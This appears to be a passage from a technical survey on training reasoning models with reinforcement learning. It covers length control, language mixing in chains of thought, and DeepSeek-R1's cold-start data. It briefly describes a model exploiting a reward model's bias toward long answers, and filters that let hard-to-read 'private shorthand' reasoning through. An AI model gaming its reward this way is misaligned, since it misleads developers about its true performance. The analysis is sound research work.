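With the chosen α of 0.33, a correct answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0, so it gains nothing from being short. Comparing length with the group's average also allows longer answers to questions that need them.

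They chose α by looking for the largest value at which a correct answer of average length almost never got a negative advantage. They also dropped groups in which every answer earned the maximum reward, where length would have been the only difference left.

| | Before training | GRPO | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto: score | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Average tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |
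| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500: accuracy | 92.1% | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| Average tokens | 3,994 | 5,006 | 1,764 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024: accuracy | 52.4% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Average tokens | 13,213 | 11,079 | 7,923 |

Qwen3-8B learned from preference rewards, so its result shows that rescaling can stop a model from exploiting a reward model's bias toward long responses. The DeepSeek model learned from verifiable rewards on mathematics. GRPO lengthened its responses on MATH-500 by 25% without raising accuracy, which is a clear case of form drift. On AIME 2024, GRPO both improved accuracy and shortened responses, so a benchmark average could have hidden both changes.

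These are good results, but the DeepSeek model had already learned R1's long style of reasoning before this training. Removing inherited padding may be easier than controlling length in a base model that is still learning to reason. With rewards of 0 and 1, rescaling also does not directly discourage long wrong answers, which the length bias in the loss should affect most.

Li and colleagues argue that additive penalties lead to rapid shortening and poor performance. Their additive runs degraded at every penalty strength they tried. Training with Kimi k1.5's penalty also collapsed, although they give no figures for this. But Nohara and colleagues got their best AIME 2024 result for Qwen3-4B-Base with ALP, which is also additive. ALP penalises length less on questions the model usually gets wrong, and that may matter more than whether the penalty is additive or multiplicative.

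Mu and colleagues also had some success with an additive reward that gave right answers a bonus for being shorter than average, but only on questions the model got right at least 75% of the time. Together with an 8,192-token limit, this reward cut DeepScaleR's average length by 25.8%, compared with 5.6% for the limit alone, while accuracy stayed close to its original level. With a 4,096-token limit, the reward reduced length by less, and accuracy fell by about two points.

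### Answers that are too short and too long

All these controls need a target length, and the shortest is rarely the best. Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics peaked at an intermediate length. The same pattern appeared in programming, and they examined what went wrong at shorter and longer lengths.

When responses were too short, the model often hadn't settled on an answer. Its answers were scattered, and the most common one was less often right. When responses were too long, the answers were scattered again, but the most common one was right more often. This pattern held in most of the settings examined closely, although for Qwen3-4B-Base the scatter simply increased with length.

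If the most common answer among a model's samples is getting worse, the length penalty is probably removing necessary reasoning. If the most common answer is still improving while individual answers get worse, shortening the responses may help, unless the developer plans to take a majority vote.

There is no universal best length. Nohara and colleagues found that training Qwen3-1.7B without a length penalty did as well as the best penalised run or slightly better. The best penalty strength also varied between methods and models, so finding it currently requires several training runs.

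### Telling the causes apart in a run

The cheapest checks need no further training, so they should come first.

1. **Compare the training logs with saved checkpoints on fixed questions.** If length rises only in the logs, the training questions have probably become harder, and changing the loss would not help.

2. **Change only the token limit.** Run the last checkpoint before a limit increase under both the old limit and the new one. Any immediate difference comes from responses that the old limit cut off. If many responses reach even the new limit, read some of them before raising it again. Endless repetition calls for overlong reward shaping, while unfinished but sensible work may justify more tokens.

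3. **Test the reward for a length preference.** Add harmless padding to some answers and score them again. A verifiable reward should not change unless it contains a length term. If a reward model gives the padded answers higher scores, retrain it on pairs matched for length, or rescale its scores.

4. **Train two branches from one checkpoint.** Start before most of the growth, and change only the divisor in the loss. Keep the division by the standard deviation in both branches, along with the same questions, token limit and KL penalty. If wrong answers grow less in the corrected branch, the difference estimates the effect of dividing by length. With PPO, run a separate comparison between the existing λ and λ = 1. Several random seeds are worth the cost, since a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

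5. **Find out whether the remaining length is useful.** Train further branches with mild length penalties of different strengths, and compare accuracy separately on easy and hard questions. Length that disappears without lowering accuracy was drift. If accuracy falls only on hard questions, the penalty should depend on difficulty. If it falls everywhere, even a mild penalty is removing reasoning that the model needs.

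The causes can interact, so the effects in these tests may not add up to the total growth. For example, a higher token limit lets a biased loss lengthen wrong answers further. When two causes seem important, a fourth branch with both changes will show whether fixing them together does more than the separate results suggest.

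## Why reasoning models mix languages, and whether mixing helps

As with extra length, a developer who wants to remove language mixing should first find out whether it helps the model. DeepSeek's explanation implies that it doesn't. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text, which may have caused the mixing when no reward discouraged it. While training R1, DeepSeek also noticed that mixing was especially common when the training questions came in several languages.

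This explains why the two languages were Chinese and English and why nothing stopped the model from using both, but not why a model would switch in the middle of an argument. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues point out that models rarely see such switching in pretraining, because people do it far more in speech than in writing. They argue that models switch because it helps them reason.

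### What mixed reasoning looks like

Most of their examples come from QwQ-32B-Preview, the Alibaba reasoning model. Asked in Chinese to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, it wrote:

> 对于positive y-axis, θ is π/2 radians

Only the first word, meaning "for", is Chinese, but other lines in the same response are entirely Chinese. The final answer is correct. A model can also switch for whole sentences. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* gives the example of a question asking how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model finds the least common multiple in English, lists its multiples in Chinese and returns to English for the conclusion.

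Li and colleagues found four patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview's language switches. Most often, the model switched for a short phrase that is more precise or takes fewer tokens in the other language. For example, "undefined" is one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two each. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often failed to solve the problem anyway.

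### Three explanations

Mixing could be a by-product of bilingual pretraining that the reward never corrects, or a habit that training reinforces because switching helps. A third possibility is that the model simply reasons better in one of its languages. Switching then pays only as a way of reaching the stronger language, and training should eventually move nearly all the reasoning into it. The explanations predict different results:

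| | By-product | Switching helps | One language is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers compared with single-language answers to the same question | Equally accurate | More accurate | More accurate only than answers in the weaker language |
| Mixing during training | No steady direction | Rises | Rises, then gives way to the stronger language |
| Training the model to use one language | Costs nothing | Costs accuracy in either language | Costs accuracy only in the weaker language |

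A rise in mixing during training is weak evidence by itself, because GRPO also reinforces habits that merely accompany right answers.

### Which stage of training causes it

Li and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training on the 500 MATH questions in Chinese.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Questions with a switch | Tokens per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 668 |
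| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 217 |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 586 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 3,575 |
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 7,049 |
| R1 | Verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 688 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the critical stage for language mixing. Fine-tuning and human feedback suppress mixing, presumably because the example responses keep to one language and people prefer responses that do. The Qwen models fit this account well. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about nine times as often per token as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so its longer responses alone can't explain why it switched more.

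The DeepSeek models fit Li and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning less well. R1-Zero is the clearest test because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. It mixed languages on only slightly more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and on far fewer than its own base model. Li and colleagues discount the base model's result because its output rambled. They call their claim preliminary because most of these models also went through other training.

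Mixing can also spread without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on reasoning examples, a process called distillation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* compared three of them with the models they started from, using logic puzzles in six languages. Average language entropy rose in all three, from 0.07 to 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B.

To see the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, Li and colleagues gave English MATH questions to checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that its developers trained further with GRPO.

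| Training step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them. This is the best evidence that training rewards mixing, but at step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher and mixing still continued to spread. The samples also seem small. All the figures are consistent with 128 responses per checkpoint, which would leave only 18 single-language responses at step 1,200.

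More seriously, the comparison may not control for the question. Li and colleagues describe it as a comparison within groups of responses, but their relative scores equal each type's average minus the average of all responses at that checkpoint. If the model mixed languages more on some questions than on others, the gap could come from the questions. A developer with full training logs can control for this by comparing the two types of response within each group that contains both.

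Mixing also increases with difficulty. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, the entropy of the distilled Llama-70B model was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Li and colleagues interpret the same trend in QwQ-32B-Preview as evidence that the model mixes languages as a strategy for hard problems. But the trend would also appear if a model switched languages when it was stuck, or if it fell back on its stronger language.

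### Blocking the switches

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing helps by forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to answer Chinese questions entirely in Chinese. At each generation step, they set the probability of every English word to zero but left mathematical notation alone. Accuracy on the 500 MATH questions fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, p = 0.0017).

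On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model answers these questions better in Chinese, because its pretraining data contained so many of them in Chinese, but still tends to switch to English. The result fits the idea that the model is stronger in one language, and that which language is stronger depends on the material.

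The MATH result shows that the ban lowered accuracy, but not that mixing helps. The ban could have lowered accuracy by making the model continue from text it would rarely write. Suppose that at some point the model would write "undefined" 90% of the time and a Chinese equivalent the other 10%. The ban forces it to use the Chinese. After three such choices, the model is continuing from text it would have written only about once in a thousand attempts. A model that had learned to reason only in Chinese might not have this problem.

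The ban also removes phrases like "wait a minute". If QwQ-32B-Preview usually starts checking its work with an English phrase, it may check less often when it can't use one. That would lower accuracy even if English were no better than Chinese for reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may itself reduce performance. A useful control would be to ban an equal number of likely Chinese words and measure how much accuracy falls.

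*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* applied a similar restriction to three distilled R1 models, allowing only certain scripts while they solved logic puzzles. The models were about as accurate as with unrestricted reasoning when limited to Chinese characters on Chinese questions or Latin letters on English ones. So the restriction isn't always harmful, although these models mixed languages much less on such questions, so there was less mixing to prevent.

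For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy considerably. For Hindi questions, Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. The models did worst when they had to reason in the question's own script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script worked no better than allowing only one, although it should have if switching itself helped. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of language matters more than the mixing, at least for these models and puzzles.

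Training a model to keep to one language is a better test of whether mixing helps than forcing it to, because training lets the model adapt. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. With a reward for correctness alone, the model kept to the target language only 8.7% of the time and reached 60.5% accuracy. With an added reward for language, it kept to the target language 99.8% of the time and reached 60.1% accuracy. DeepSeek found a slight loss of performance when it tested a language reward, but neither result suggests that reasoning depends heavily on free choice of language.

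### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues also tried to improve QwQ-32B-Preview's switching. They took points where the model switched languages, and others where both languages were fairly likely, and generated the rest of the response with and without a switch. They counted a switch as beneficial if only the response with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the response without it did. In the test portion of the MATH data, 241 switches were beneficial, 204 were harmful and 1,699 made no difference.

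Those counts suggest that the average switch helps very little. Any small change early in a long chain of thought will sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, so random changes of wording would also produce about as many beneficial cases as harmful ones.

They then trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's activations as input and predicts whether a switch will be beneficial, neutral or harmful. During generation, they blocked switches that the probe predicted would be harmful and forced those it predicted would be beneficial. Accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the data. On Gaokao Cloze, about two-thirds of the interventions encouraged English, so the method did more than keep the model in Chinese.

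The gains are small for the size of the tests. Each split kept about a fifth of the questions for testing, or roughly 100 for MATH and 24 for Gaokao Cloze, so the improvement on Gaokao Cloze was less than one question per split. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each helpful intervention and subtracting one for each harmful one. On Gaokao Cloze, the average score per position was 0.00014 with a standard deviation of 0.0040, which is indistinguishable from zero and makes it hard to credit the probe with an improvement there. The MATH result is more convincing, but it still needs a larger test.

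However, an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, *Logic-RL* (2025), found that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles, as cited in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. Li and colleagues object that this result came from a smaller model and a single dataset, but the same criticism applies to some of their own experiments.

### Mixing by design

Deliberate mixing has produced clearer benefits. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer Korean questions. They had a larger model write reasoning examples mostly in English, with names, quotations and key terms in Korean, and kept only examples with 5% to 20% Korean characters. For comparison, they trained versions on reasoning entirely in English or entirely in Korean.

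| Model and test | English | Korean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, general knowledge and reasoning | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

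Mixed reasoning did best in five of the six comparisons. Son and colleagues say this is because English supports stronger reasoning, while the Korean terms prevent mistranslation of the question. This explanation is plausible and would explain why mixing beat English on both tests of Korean language and culture, but barely on general knowledge. Each score comes from a single evaluation, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

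These results show that a model can benefit from a carefully chosen mixture of languages, but they may not apply to the mixing R1-Zero developed, since nobody selected its language switches to preserve the wording of a question.

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about each question in whichever language had given the better answer to similar questions. With Qwen3-4B, reasoning in another language succeeded where English reasoning failed on roughly 3% to 9% of all the grade-school problems in MGSM, depending on the language. Some of these successes were luck, because a second attempt in English would also have solved some of the problems. Training the model to choose its language raised accuracy on MGSM by 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B and by 0.45 points for the larger Qwen3-32B.

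The gains were generally larger on questions about culture, for which Ye and colleagues trained separate versions of the models. On FORK, a test of food customs around the world, Qwen3-4B improved by 4.35 points and Qwen3-32B by only 0.73. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-32B gained less than one point on each of the study's four tests, which suggests that stronger models gain less from changing language.

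The kind of mixing also seems to matter. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed over 80,000 chains of thought and found that correct answers were associated with reasoning mainly in English and with switches that used the right words for the intended meaning. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. The analysis accounted for differences between models, languages and questions, but these are still correlations, and a model may switch more often because it is already having difficulty.

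### Reversion to a dominant language

A model that starts out reasoning in a weaker language should switch to a stronger one during training. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found this switch and named it cross-lingual collapse. It used GRPO to train three small models on GSM8K translated into five languages, and measured the share of words in the target language.

| Model and language | Accuracy before and after | Target-language words before and after |
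|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| OLMo2-1B, Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |

Llama's Ukrainian responses disappeared between about steps 100 and 250, as its accuracy rose sharply. This follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose 14 of 16 responses are in Ukrainian and half of them are right, while both English responses are right. The group mean is 0.5625, so each English response gets an advantage of +0.88, while the Ukrainian ones average −0.13. The update makes English more likely, the next group contains more of it, and the process repeats.

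The paper attributes the worst collapses to languages with little pretraining data. That is only part of the explanation, because Llama stopped using Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. OLMo2, which was trained almost entirely on English, stopped using all five languages. Chance may also matter, since a model must happen to produce some English before training can reinforce it. Llama's accuracy in Thai rose by 16 points with little drop in its use of Thai, so a large improvement doesn't require a change of language.

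Harder questions can trigger the collapse. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K alone, 94.0% of Qwen's words on that test were Korean. When the training data also included harder problems, 14.5% were Korean. Accuracy on Korean MATH questions was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them, though some of that gain probably came from practice on more difficult mathematics.

Restricting sampling during training largely prevented the collapse. The researchers used top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, in this case up to a total probability of 80%. Llama's reasoning on GSM8K then remained 81.9% Ukrainian. This supports the explanation that collapse begins with rare English responses, because training can't reinforce responses the model never samples. Accuracy reached 64.2%, so about 10 of the original 17 points of improvement didn't need English.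 The other 7 may have come from English or from the wider range of solutions that unrestricted sampling allows.

Adding Korean to the Ukrainian training data did not stop the model from moving to English. Adding Korean, Chinese and English kept its reasoning 79.6% Ukrainian, but accuracy fell to 63.5%. A language consistency reward also preserved Ukrainian but reduced accuracy somewhat.

DeepSeek-AI warns that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. But Lin and Jurgens found that questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led models to reason mainly in Chinese. Reasoning can also drift toward the language of the task. In Feng and colleagues' translation experiments, it moved from English into the language of the translation.

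Collapse can make the reasoning easier or harder to read, depending on the reader. An auditor who knows only English would find Llama's later reasoning easier to follow than its original Ukrainian, while a Ukrainian student might not be able to follow it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests letting the model reason freely and then write a short explanation in the user's language. That would help the student, but an auditor would still need the original reasoning, because the explanation might leave out or misstate what the model did.

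## Restoring form with cold-start data

A cold start is supervised fine-tuning on a small set of readable reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, so that the model already writes in the desired form when reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek made R1's cold-start examples by rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning while trying to keep the methods R1-Zero had learned.

### How DeepSeek made the examples

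The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* has seven steps:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied questions that require reasoning.
2. R1-Zero answered each question several times at a sampling temperature of 1.0, high enough to produce varied solutions.
3. Programs kept the responses that had a correct final answer and a readable format. For mathematics, they used the algebra library SymPy, which can recognise that two differently written expressions are equal. Other rules rejected repetition and mixed languages.
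4. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational first person.
5. A language model rewrote more responses in the same style, with the annotators' versions as examples in its prompt. DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3 tidy the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question.
6. People checked the model's rewriting for quality and consistency.
7. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the results for two to three epochs, or passes through the data.

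Translation is still useful after a filter for mixed languages, because a response written entirely in the wrong language could pass the filter.

R1-Zero usually followed its reasoning with just a final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution for each example. DeepSeek prompted it to stay faithful to the reasoning, without adding new steps or trying to solve the question itself. For very simple sums, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the whole response, guided by examples with only two or three sentences of reasoning. This was meant to limit length, but DeepSeek still found that the finished R1 overthought simple questions.

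Programming problems needed an extra step, because a program can't select correct solutions without tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test cases. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and selected from the rest tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

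One weakness of the procedure is that the automatic correctness check comes before the rewriting. A rewritten solution can lose a step and still end with the right answer, and only the human check would catch this. A developer could add an automatic check by cutting off the end of the rewritten reasoning and testing whether another model still reaches the same answer.

The fine-tuning is brief. DeepSeek used batches of 128 examples, so three epochs on 5,000 examples would take about 117 updates, compared with 10,400 training steps for R1-Zero. Creating the data for both of R1's fine-tuning stages took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero. However, DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero before it could collect that model's reasoning.

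### The stages after the cold start

DeepSeek calls the intermediate versions of R1 Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning on the cold-start examples |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language |
| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples |
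| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests |

The language reward in the second stage was necessary because a cold start alone does not keep the language stable during reinforcement learning.

Marjanović and colleagues point out that DeepSeek went back to the base model for the second round of fine-tuning, which produced Dev3, rather than continuing from Dev2. Dev3 could therefore inherit Dev2's habits only through the examples that Dev2 generated, and DeepSeek had a chance to remove any bad habits from that text before training on it.

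About 600,000 of those examples were reasoning samples from Dev2. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and many came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, though not for greetings such as "hello". DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, no technical formatting, and reasoning that began with what the user needed.

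DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 in the first reinforcement learning stage to 0.7 in the last, because higher values produced incoherent text there. It does not explain why the last stage was more sensitive. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are two possible tokens and the less likely one has a probability of 1%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces that to about 0.14%. Over 50 such choices, the chance of picking at least one unlikely token falls from about 40% to 7%. This makes long responses more coherent, since one odd token can disrupt everything after it, but the model also tries fewer unusual solutions.

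### Selecting examples for form

DeepSeek produced the 600,000 reasoning samples by rejection sampling, generating several responses to each question and keeping only those that were correct and passed filters for mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks. When no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer.

If $\pi(o)$ is the probability that the model writes response $o$ to a question, the accepted responses follow the distribution

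$$q(o) = \frac{\pi(o)\,a(o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi(o')\,a(o')}$$

where $a(o)$ is 1 if the filters accept the response and 0 if they reject it. The filters remove the faults they can detect and leave the odds among all other responses unchanged. Suppose 70% of a model's correct responses are clear, 20% mix languages and 10% use a private shorthand that the filters miss. After filtering, 87.5% are clear and 12.5% use the shorthand, so the undetected fault has become more common. A person still needs to read a sample of what the filters accept.

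Filters for form can also favor short responses. If a model has a 2% chance of switching languages in every 1,000 tokens, about 96% of its 2,000-token responses will pass a language filter, but only 67% of its 20,000-token ones. The training set will contain too few long solutions, and probably too few hard questions. Generating several responses per question helps, because a hard question stays in the set if even one response passes. DeepSeek's data still contained long reasoning after filtering, with mathematics examples averaging about 6,100 tokens and programming examples about 7,400.

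### Did readability cost accuracy?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives benchmark scores for every stage. CNMO is China's national high school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about output format.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
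| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. Dev1 is the base model after brief fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of making R1-Zero's reasoning readable. R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of its training, so the cold start seems to have raised the base model's accuracy there by about 43 points. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's lower reasoning scores to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

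Dev3 is better evidence about whether restoring form reduces accuracy. It also had no reinforcement learning of its own, and its reasoning examples had all passed the filters for form, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. A model can therefore reason readably and still be as accurate as R1-Zero on that test, at least if the filters worked.

The results on the other two reasoning benchmarks are less clear, because even the finished R1 scored 4 points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and 9 points lower on CNMO. Making the output readable may have caused some of this difference. But R1-Zero also had more reinforcement learning, with a doubled token limit for its last 2,200 steps, while R1's first reinforcement learning stage kept the original limit. Training R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, less than half as many as R1-Zero. R1 also had to learn general tasks, and its rewards covered more than correctness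 and format.

A fairer test would be to fine-tune two copies of the base model, one on R1-Zero's original responses and one on rewritten versions of the same responses, and then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. Any difference in accuracy would come from the rewriting.

The benchmarks are also weak evidence of how readable the reasoning became. The IF-Eval score rose by 25 points between R1-Zero and Dev1, but a model can follow formatting instructions in its answer after a confused chain of thought. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 53.6 to 77.0, but DeepSeek gave the judge only the final summary, and R1-Zero's summaries contained little more than the answer. Adding a worked solution to the summary could have produced much of that gain without any improvement in the reasoning text.

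### How much data to use

A small cold-start set seems to be enough to establish a style, but not to teach all of R1-Zero's skill. Reinforcement learning can then make up most of the difference. Dev2 regained 15 of the 19 points that separated Dev1 from R1-Zero on AIME.

Dev3's much higher scores suggest that more data helps, but Dev3 also learned from a better teacher, Dev2, which had been through reinforcement learning after its cold start. DeepSeek did not separate the two effects in its stage comparison.

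Keeping the first set small may also have an advantage. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond how humans currently think. If so, rewriting much of it in a human style could remove useful methods along with the confusing prose. A small set leaves reinforcement learning more freedom to change the reasoning, but for the same reason it protects less against new drift.

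### Whose style to use

DeepSeek chose the first person mainly to make its product more appealing, because it believed users find this style more intuitive and engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, while R1 more often writes "I". One mathematics example used to train Dev3 includes the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down."

*DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering choices and is not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. DeepSeek preferred examples that began by understanding the problem and later reflected on and verified the solution. R1's habit of writing "wait" and checking a step is therefore weak evidence that reflection emerged from reinforcement learning, though the checking may still be useful.

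The same applies to the structure of its reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 consistently defines the problem, breaks it down, and re-examines its solution several times before answering, which is close to the pattern DeepSeek asked for. In a preliminary comparison, they found a similar process in Alibaba's Qwen3 but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so capable models don't all need to reason in R1's style.

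Readability and a human voice are separate choices. Translating stray phrases, removing repetition and breaking up long paragraphs make an argument easier to follow, but changing "we" to "I" does not make the algebra easier to check. A developer who mainly wants to audit the reasoning could edit for readability and keep an impersonal style, which would probably carry less risk of unwarranted trust.

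### Data for reasoning in the user's language

DeepSeek's fine-tuning data was mainly in Chinese and English, which leaves most of the world's languages uncovered. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in most open data. OpenThoughts3 and NVIDIA's first Nemotron post-training dataset contain reasoning only in English. For the second Nemotron dataset, NVIDIA translated prompts and answers into five languages but left the reasoning in English. Alibaba has not released the data behind Qwen3.

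The same work shows how developers can now skip the R1-Zero stage. Its basic English set pairs about 1.7 million questions with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an existing open model. Using an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch to supply the examples, but the new model will tend to write like gpt-oss-120b.

Mofakhami and colleagues, who work at Cohere, wanted a model to reason in whatever language the user wrote in. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on three kinds of data mixed within each batch:

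- English reasoning, to teach problem solving.
- Reasoning translated into 44 other languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples for most of them.
- About 4.9 million ordinary instructions and answers in 67 languages, with an empty space where the reasoning would go.

They removed English examples that mixed languages or discussed translation, since these translate badly. They also removed prompts with requirements such as an exact word count.

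With only English reasoning in the training data, the model reasoned in the user's language 12.8% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. Adding the translated reasoning raised this to 86.1%. Adding the ordinary instructions raised it further, and the final model exceeded 93% on each of six benchmarks. A chain of thought counted as successful if it was mostly in the right language, so some successful chains may still have contained foreign words.

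The instructions without reasoning had a surprisingly large effect on languages for which the model had seen no translated reasoning. On grade-school mathematics in these languages, increasing the share of such instructions in the data from zero to 10% raised the rate of reasoning in the user's language from 46% to 89%, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. Presumably the model learned to match its output to the language of the prompt and applied this to its reasoning. The best share was about 20% to 30%. At around 40%, the model increasingly skipped its reasoning.

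Mofakhami and colleagues also found that the number of languages with translated reasoning mattered. On grade-school mathematics, the rate in untrained languages was 14% for models trained on one such language and 60% for a model trained on ten. On a test of instruction following, the rates were 10% and 16%, so the habit does not transfer equally well to every task.

They also trained a version on the same data with all the reasoning in English. This comparison isolates the loss in accuracy from a change in form much better than a comparison of DeepSeek's stages does. The table gives average accuracy across all the languages tested on two mathematics benchmarks, MGSM and the harder PolyMath.

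| Test | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (grade school) | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| PolyMath, medium | 51.2% | 37.9% |
| PolyMath, high | 26.9% | 15.6% |
| PolyMath, top | 6.2% | 2.6% |

The relative loss of accuracy grew with problem difficulty, from about 4% on MGSM to 58% at the top level. On English questions, where both models reasoned in English, the multilingual model was slightly better at the medium and high levels. The loss therefore seems to come from reasoning in other languages, not from a general decline in skill. Errors in the translated examples are one likely cause, since hard problems need long chains in which a single mistake can spoil the result. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, which might have reduced the gap. On the other four benchmarks, which covered culture, common sense, instruction following and open-ended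 writing, accuracy fell by less than three points or rose slightly.

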